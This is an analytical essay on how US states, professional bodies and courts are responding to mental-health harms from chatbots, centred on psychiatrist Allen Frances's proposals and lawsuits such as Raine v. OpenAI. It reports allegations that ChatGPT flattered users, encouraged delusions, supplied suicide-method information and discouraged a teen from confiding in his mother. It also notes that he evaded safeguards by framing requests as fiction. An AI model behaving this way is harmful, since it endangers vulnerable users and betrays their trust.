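| California SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations | Publish and follow a suicide protocol, and remind known minors to take breaks | Suits by injured users | Probably |

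A company can avoid laws based on therapy claims, as it can avoid FDA regulation, by not making those claims. Laws like California's SB 243 apply based on what a chatbot can do, so they are more likely to cover the products that most people use. But SB 243 mainly addresses suicide and self-harm. It does not require a chatbot to stop agreeing with delusions, such as a user's belief that the neighbours are spies. It requires a crisis protocol but no trial to show that the protocol helps.

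The Illinois act had the perverse early effect of cutting off a therapy chatbot while leaving ChatGPT available. *US regulators struggle to keep up with the fast-moving and complicated landscape of AI therapy apps* (The Star, 2025) reports that the therapy chatbot Ash blocked users in the state and showed them a message complaining that the law had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". Ash's maker has an obvious interest in saying so, but in the company's own later test, Ash gave harmful replies far less often than ChatGPT did. HMP Global, summarizing the same Associated Press report, also notes that many state laws do not cover general-purpose chatbots.

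Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that licenses professionals, told the Associated Press that the act's goal was to ensure that only licensed therapists do therapy. The act serves that goal well by stopping companies from using a therapist's authority to sell software. A user who knows that ChatGPT is not a therapist may also trust it less, but many people who confide in it already know this.

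By June 2026, states were increasingly regulating AI despite Trump's order, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026). Protecting children and teenagers was a major part of this activity, as PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors as Federal Action Remains Uncertain* (2026) describes. Laws that depend on the user's age can cover general-purpose chatbots, but they do not protect the adults in Frances's case reports. In *Governing AI for Mental Health*, the psychologist Aldhalimi cites the differences between states as a reason for a federal framework.

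### What Frances says about the states

Frances's articles on regulation, children and lawsuits do not discuss the Illinois act. A Psychiatric Times column by another writer cited the ban on 22 August 2025. Frances has commented on the states only in general terms. In the August survey, he and Ramos wrote that many states were trying to regulate but found lobbying hard to resist. In December 2026 he told Webb that he approved of limits for minors but conceded that many evade them, again without naming a law.

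Frances's own proposal for minors is stricter than most of these laws. In September 2025 he wanted to ban chatbots for everyone under 18. The open letter he promoted in December is less strict on this point, since it would ban AI companions for minors but only limit their use of general-purpose chatbots. It also calls for real age verification, human help in a crisis, independent safety testing before launch, and long-term memory that is off by default. The psychologist Nate Thoma and the AI researcher Mandy McLean, his co-authors on the December article, organized the letter.

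Evasion is a serious problem for a ban. Frances cites an estimate that 38% of children aged 8 to 12 already use social networks despite age limits. Stronger age checks would catch more of them, but adults would also have to prove their age, perhaps by showing identity documents to companies that Frances does not trust with private data. A teenager who falsely claims to be 18 would also lose any protections the chatbot has for minors, which is a reason to require safe replies for every user, with or without a ban.

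### Hybrid therapy under a ban

Frances recommends hybrid therapy, in which a human clinician treats the patient and a chatbot assists between sessions under instructions that clinician and patient have agreed on. He told Webb that many patients already consult chatbots without telling their therapists. He argues that bringing the chatbot into treatment as an assistant is safer than leaving patients to consult it in secret, often late at night. In September 2025 he was more cautious about young people, for whom he would allow hybrid therapy only with very carefully selected patients and chatbots.

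The Illinois act appears to forbid much of this, though Frances has not said so. Suppose a therapist in Chicago is treating a woman with panic disorder, and together they write instructions for her chatbot. The instructions tell it to coach her through planned bus journeys, refuse repeated reassurance about her heart, and tell her to phone the therapist if she starts avoiding work. On a plain reading of the act, the therapist has allowed AI to communicate therapeutically with a client and could face a $10,000 fine. The therapist could argue that the patient was using her own account, but that defence is weak because the therapist helped write the instructions.

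If the therapist never mentions chatbots, the woman can have the same conversations on her own and the therapist has broken no rule. In this case the law discourages the supervised use that Frances thinks is safer but doesn't restrict unsupervised use. Nevada's restriction on professionals creates a similar problem. Utah's law, which relies on disclosure and privacy, leaves more room for hybrid therapy.

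Supporters of a ban could fairly answer that nobody has shown Frances's version to be safe. He told Webb that setting up such an assistant takes little time and no technical skill, but cited no trial of one. The chatbot might drift from its instructions in a long conversation, and the therapist would not know unless the patient shared the transcript. Frances also pointed out that conversations with a chatbot lack the legal privilege that protects what patients tell their therapists, so a court could demand them in a custody dispute.

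Illinois could meet most of these objections without banning all therapeutic contact by chatbots. It could allow chatbots that work under a clinician's written plan if the patient consents and the clinician regularly reads the conversations. The act already makes clinicians responsible for AI support tasks, so this would extend an existing rule. These conditions would make hybrid therapy slower and more expensive than Frances suggests.

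### What he asks of professional bodies

In *Warning*, Frances called professional associations weak, passive, disorganized, slow and underfunded. He wants them and training programmes to lobby "with one voice", and in September 2025 he suggested joining forces with parents' groups and journalists. The Psychiatric Times article on eating disorders makes more practical suggestions. Associations could publish consumer reports, endorse safe products, guide companies in training chatbots and help develop specialized ones.

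The charge of passivity was already unfair to the American Psychological Association, which represents psychologists, when *Warning* appeared. Six months earlier, in February 2025, the association had warned federal regulators about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025). Frances's reference list includes the association's article about its appeal to the FTC.

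The association's chief of psychology, Mitch Prinstein, submitted testimony to the Senate in September 2025. Prinstein (2025) argued that decades of research on adolescent development justify acting without waiting for long-term studies of chatbots. In November the association issued a health advisory against using chatbots and wellness apps as substitutes for professional care. Thoma (2026) reports in *AI and children's mental health* that Prinstein and Frances both signed the open letter on AI companions.

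The American Psychiatric Association, which published Frances's DSM-IV, has a tool closer to his consumer reports. Its App Advisor gives clinicians questions about an app's evidence, privacy and ease of use. But clinicians must answer them themselves, and a psychiatrist with ten minutes per patient cannot run a 50-exchange test on the latest version of ChatGPT. An association could run such tests centrally and publish the results by product and version. It would have to repeat them after every major update, which would require permanent staff and money. Frances does not say where an "underfunded" association would get them.

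Endorsing a chatbot is riskier than testing one. The eating disorders charity that launched Tessa in effect endorsed a harmful product. An association that helps develop a chatbot also has a stake in its success, so it should not rate competing products. Frances lists both jobs without mentioning this conflict. Publishing failure rates for named products would be more useful than a seal of approval and easier to correct when a product changes.

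The professions would also have to agree on what to ask for before they could speak with one voice. The American Medical Association wants Congress to prohibit chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, according to its *AI chatbots and mental health*. It also wants every chatbot to identify suicidal thoughts reliably and refer the user for help. Frances would support the second request, which covers general-purpose products, but the ban could outlaw the assistants he wants clinicians to use, depending on how Congress defined treatment.

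### What he asks of clinicians

Clinicians can follow Frances's advice without waiting for Congress or a professional body to act. He told Webb that they should always ask patients when and how often they use chatbots, what they talk about, what prompts them to start, and what happens as a result. According to Psychiatric Times' summary of his December 2025 video, he also advised psychiatrists to include chatbot-induced illness in the differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations a doctor considers. Asking about chatbot use takes a few minutes and may reveal a delusion that a chatbot has been encouraging for weeks.

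Frances and Beaver's diagnostic advice needs more care. They wrote that the influence of a chatbot or social media should "always be top of the differential diagnosis" when an eating disorder begins or worsens. But Frances reports that 70% of teenagers have used generative AI. If chatbots had no effect on eating disorders, about 70% of teenage patients would still have used one. The order of events and the content of the conversations matter more than use alone. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson told Frances that excessive chatbot use could itself be a symptom of an illness that arose independently.

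Frances spent years warning psychiatrists against fashionable diagnoses, and "folie-à-chatbot", a term he used with Webb, could become one. A clinician can record that a chatbot encouraged a patient's delusion without deciding that it caused the illness. Professional bodies could also collect and publish those records, which would be better evidence than newspaper stories.

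## Lawsuits and company liability

Frances expects little from politicians and not much more from professional bodies, so he looks to the courts. In October 2025 he interviewed Dov Grunschlag, a San Francisco employment lawyer with class action experience, for Psychiatric Times, and concluded that a class action "may be the only way we will ever have safer chatbots". In March 2026 the two discussed new lawsuits against social media companies, and Frances said successful litigation was probably the most powerful way to make AI companies protect patients. By April, when he interviewed the psychiatrists Joe Pierre and Joe Simpson, he thought legal remedies were "all we have".

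In the October article he dismissed two other kinds of pressure as too weak. He argued that companies can drag out an individual lawsuit endlessly and then settle for "chump change", and that bad press leads to better public relations but no substantive change. Neither claim fits well with what happened that autumn. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after one family sued it. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, stopped minors from having open-ended chats in November, after several families had sued. Reporters and senators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits may not have been the only cause. But Frances had written in August that bad publicity frightened OpenAI.

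### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. According to their complaint, Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. From January it gave him information about methods, and it later discouraged him from telling his mother and helped him draft a suicide note.

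The Raines claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. They also allege negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and the company did nothing. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI had the technology to cut such conversations off, because it already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material. Proving this would help the Raines show that a safer design was available.

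OpenAI responded in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. Its terms of use prohibit minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. OpenAI also argued that a federal law, Section 230, blocks the claims, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. It said Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had evaded its warnings by pretending to write about a character, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

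OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them secret. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and objected that it faulted Adam for breaking the terms of use.

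OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that it repeatedly warned Adam, but the Raines can reply that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

Frances's article about OpenAI's supposed confession came out on the day the Raines sued, but he wrote it in response to the company's post of 4 August. He doesn't mention the Raines in any of his three articles on litigation, but he has called the chatbot lawsuits as a group "the stone in the David vs Goliath battle" against reckless companies.

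On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI, a move that OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed (Superior Court of California, *Order re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The order paused every case until a coordinating judge was assigned. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court to expect 50 or more, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

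### What plaintiffs must prove

Grunschlag told Frances that injured users could sue for negligence, failure to warn, defective design, false advertising or misrepresentation. A negligence claim requires proof that the company did not take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Grunschlag thought it would count against a chatbot maker if it had not tested its product adequately, consulted mental health practitioners or reported adverse effects. Frances wants companies to do all three, so even without a new statute, a court could penalize a company for failing to do what he asks.

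Grunschlag explained that courts in product liability cases generally exclude evidence of later safety measures, so as not to discourage them. Companies therefore need not fear that improving a chatbot will be treated as an admission of fault. Monitoring is riskier, because a company that counts its chatbot's harmful conversations creates evidence that plaintiffs could use. Plaintiffs accused social media companies of hiding similar data on how addictive their platforms were. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to count, which is a good reason for Frances to want compulsory reporting as well as liability.

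**Product or service.** OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt the company from strict product liability but not from negligence. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines can argue that it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes this test. Few parents would expect a chatbot their son uses for homework to discourage him from confiding in them.

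Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. It fits chatbots badly because ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. Grunschlag told Frances that the courts had not yet settled whether the law covers chatbots. Pierre suggested that juries in two recent social media cases had rejected this kind of defence, but judges decide what a statute covers.

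Simpson said that defendants could claim First Amendment protection for a chatbot's replies, but that speech has traditionally required a human speaker. Pierre cited the 2017 conviction of a young woman in Massachusetts for involuntary manslaughter after she encouraged a friend to kill himself. The case shows that words can create liability, though the defendant was a person who knew what she was urging.

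Pierre also relied on Garcia v. Character Technologies, but he overstated the ruling. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company compared her case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games, and argued that product liability does not cover services or ideas, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that early stage, which left the question open. Pierre told Frances that she had rejected the argument that it was speech at all. Conway let the case continue, including the product liability claims so far as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed.

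Character.AI and Google settled Garcia in January 2026, along with several other families' suits, though Pierre described it as ongoing that April. The settlements ended the cases before a trial or an appeal could produce a ruling that binds other courts. They support Frances's complaint that companies can pay to get out of individual suits.

A manufacturer usually has to allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI called Adam's use "unforeseeable" a month after publishing its estimate of how many users show signs of planning suicide. That estimate came after Adam's death, so the Raines still have to show what OpenAI knew while he was using ChatGPT. The alleged flags on his messages would be better evidence of that.

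Simpson expected causation to be harder to prove than a diagnosis or the extent of the damage. He said a company would first argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom, not the cause. He compared the problem to the long debate over whether cannabis causes psychosis.

An earlier illness does not automatically defeat a claim, because tort law generally holds defendants responsible for injuries they cause to unusually vulnerable people. Most of Frances's patients would have a psychiatric history, so this rule would help them, but they must still show that the chatbot made a substantial difference. For a patient whose delusions predate the chats, the best evidence may be a change in behaviour after a particular reply, such as stopping medication on the day ChatGPT advised it.

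Plaintiffs' lawyers have an obvious reason to look for cases in which the person had no history of mental health problems. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, sued in October over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. It says he had no such history and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. These are allegations, and an undiagnosed illness leaves no record. Defendants will search families' private lives for other explanations. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services and a list of attendees. In the social media litigation, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

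Simpson mentioned one more theory, undue influence, in which a chatbot dominates a user enough to override their free will. He doubted that the theory would work, because the influencer must benefit from the victim's decision. Frances's account of engagement suggests a possible benefit, since a user who gives up friends to spend more time with a chatbot is worth more to the company that made it. The theory would not help in suicide cases, because the company loses the user.

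### Why a class action is difficult

A class action can go ahead only if a court approves, or certifies, the class. According to Grunschlag, the main conditions are that the members are numerous and identifiable from objective evidence, and that the same legal and factual issues affect them in substantially the same way. Chat logs make users easy to identify, but the last condition is a serious obstacle, and Grunschlag expected companies to argue that it isn't met.

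Some questions apply to all ChatGPT users, such as how OpenAI tested GPT-4o and why the model flattered people, but the answers would not settle who was injured. Adam Raine died at 16. Allan Brooks, who sued at 48, says ChatGPT caused him to develop a delusional disorder. Both used GPT-4o, but a jury would have to read different conversations, consider different medical histories and value different losses.

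Suppose 10,000 people became psychotic after months of heavy chatbot use, and the chatbot caused the illness in 2,000 of them. Group statistics might show that there were extra cases without showing whose illness the chatbot caused. Each person would then have only a 20% chance of having been injured by the chatbot, well short of the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts require. No one could prove a claim without evidence from their own conversations, and gathering that evidence for each person would defeat the purpose of a class action.

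Even what a company knew may differ from one lawsuit to another. In April 2026 federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful death suit against OpenAI in favour of the California cases. He reasoned that failure to warn depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. In the social media litigation, a lawyer for Meta opposed trying even two plaintiffs' claims together, calling them "fundamentally different cases", as Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* reports.

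Class actions work better when a company has done the same thing to everyone. Edelson PC (2026), the Raines' law firm, reports a $1.5 billion settlement in the first certified copyright class action against an AI company, Anthropic. Copying a book harms each author in much the same way, whatever the author's state of mind. A proposed class action filed in October 2026 concerns OpenAI's collection of children's data, which is also fairly uniform.

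California's coordinated proceeding offers injured users some of what Frances wanted from a class action. One judge handles the evidence and legal arguments, while each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and can have a separate trial. The lawyers who asked for it cited a 1992 appeal decision that favoured coordinating about 600 breast implant suits, although the makers, designs and injuries differed. They estimated that the first eight chatbot cases would require testimony from at least 20 company staff and 15 experts. Sharing that work makes each suit cheaper, and a company facing 50 plaintiffs cannot treat each suit as an isolated nuisance. However, people who never sue get nothing, and patients with severe mental illness may be among the least able to find a lawyer.

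### The verdicts and settlements Frances cites

Two verdicts against social media companies in March 2026 greatly encouraged Frances. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube to be addictive, and awarded $6 million. In New Mexico, a jury found that Meta had concealed risks to children, and the company was ordered to pay $375 million for violating state consumer protection law. Frances called the cases "court battles against Big AI", but neither was about a chatbot.

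Grunschlag argued more modestly in Psychiatric Times that the verdicts might predict how juries would react to AI companies, and that the successful legal theories could apply to those companies too, though he acknowledged that people use social media and chatbots differently. The Los Angeles jury blamed the design of the platforms, which resembles Frances's argument about engagement. The case is less useful for proving that a particular chatbot reply worsened a delusion.

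The verdicts also undermine Frances's preference for class actions, because an individual plaintiff won the first case and a state attorney general won the second. The amounts are small for Meta. Even the larger penalty was less than its average daily revenue in 2024, which was about $450 million. The threat to the company is that it could lose many more such cases, since thousands of similar suits are pending.

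Frances's main historical example is tobacco, which he says a class action "tamed". The cigarette companies' 1998 agreement was a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 states, who had sued largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had rejected a nationwide class of addicted smokers, partly because their claims differed too much from one another. His later article calls the agreement a "$200 billion legal judgment", though its reference list cites it as the Master Settlement Agreement.

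He also credits the settlement and the accompanying regulation with cutting adult smoking from 43% to 12%. The 43% figure dates from the mid-1960s. By 1998 the rate was already about 24%, so roughly three fifths of the fall came before the settlement.

His opioid example has similar problems. Frances writes that "a successful lawsuit" bankrupted the Sackler family's company, Purdue Pharma, and is recovering $7.4 billion. Purdue went bankrupt under thousands of suits, many from states and local governments, and the $7.4 billion comes from a negotiated settlement. The example also weakens his case for treating chatbots like drugs, because the FDA approved Purdue's OxyContin before it went on sale and this did not prevent the harm. The lawsuits came only after many people had died.

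### Suits by states

State attorneys general fit Frances's analogy much better than a class of patients does, and they have begun to sue. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in January 2026 over deceptive practices and manipulative conversations with minors, Pierre told Frances. Florida sued OpenAI in June, in what Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first state-led suit against the company and Altman. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints have long passages of text in common.

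The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. Their examples of harm include encouraging suicide, paranoia and delusions, and they treat sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. They also allege that OpenAI rushed out new models with too little safety testing. Frances criticizes the company on similar grounds.

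A state that sues over deception does not need to certify a class, and it can often win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular person's illness. It has to show what OpenAI told the public and why that was misleading. The suits rest largely on general consumer law, which a federal challenge to state AI laws would not easily remove. A state can also ask a court to order a company to change its conduct. The tobacco settlement required payments and restricted advertising, and a settlement with OpenAI could require independent stress tests and published failure rates.

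The comparison with tobacco is imperfect. By 1998 researchers had spent decades establishing that smoking causes cancer, while nobody yet knows how often chatbots cause psychosis. The states emphasize children more than adults with severe mental illness. Their complaints also cover bad tax advice, data collection and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so the states could settle for concessions that do little for psychiatric patients. Any settlement money might go to state budgets, leaving the Raines and other families to pursue their own claims.

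Frances wrote in April that control of AI companies would come from legal liability, not politicians, though the attorneys general of all ten states are themselves elected politicians.
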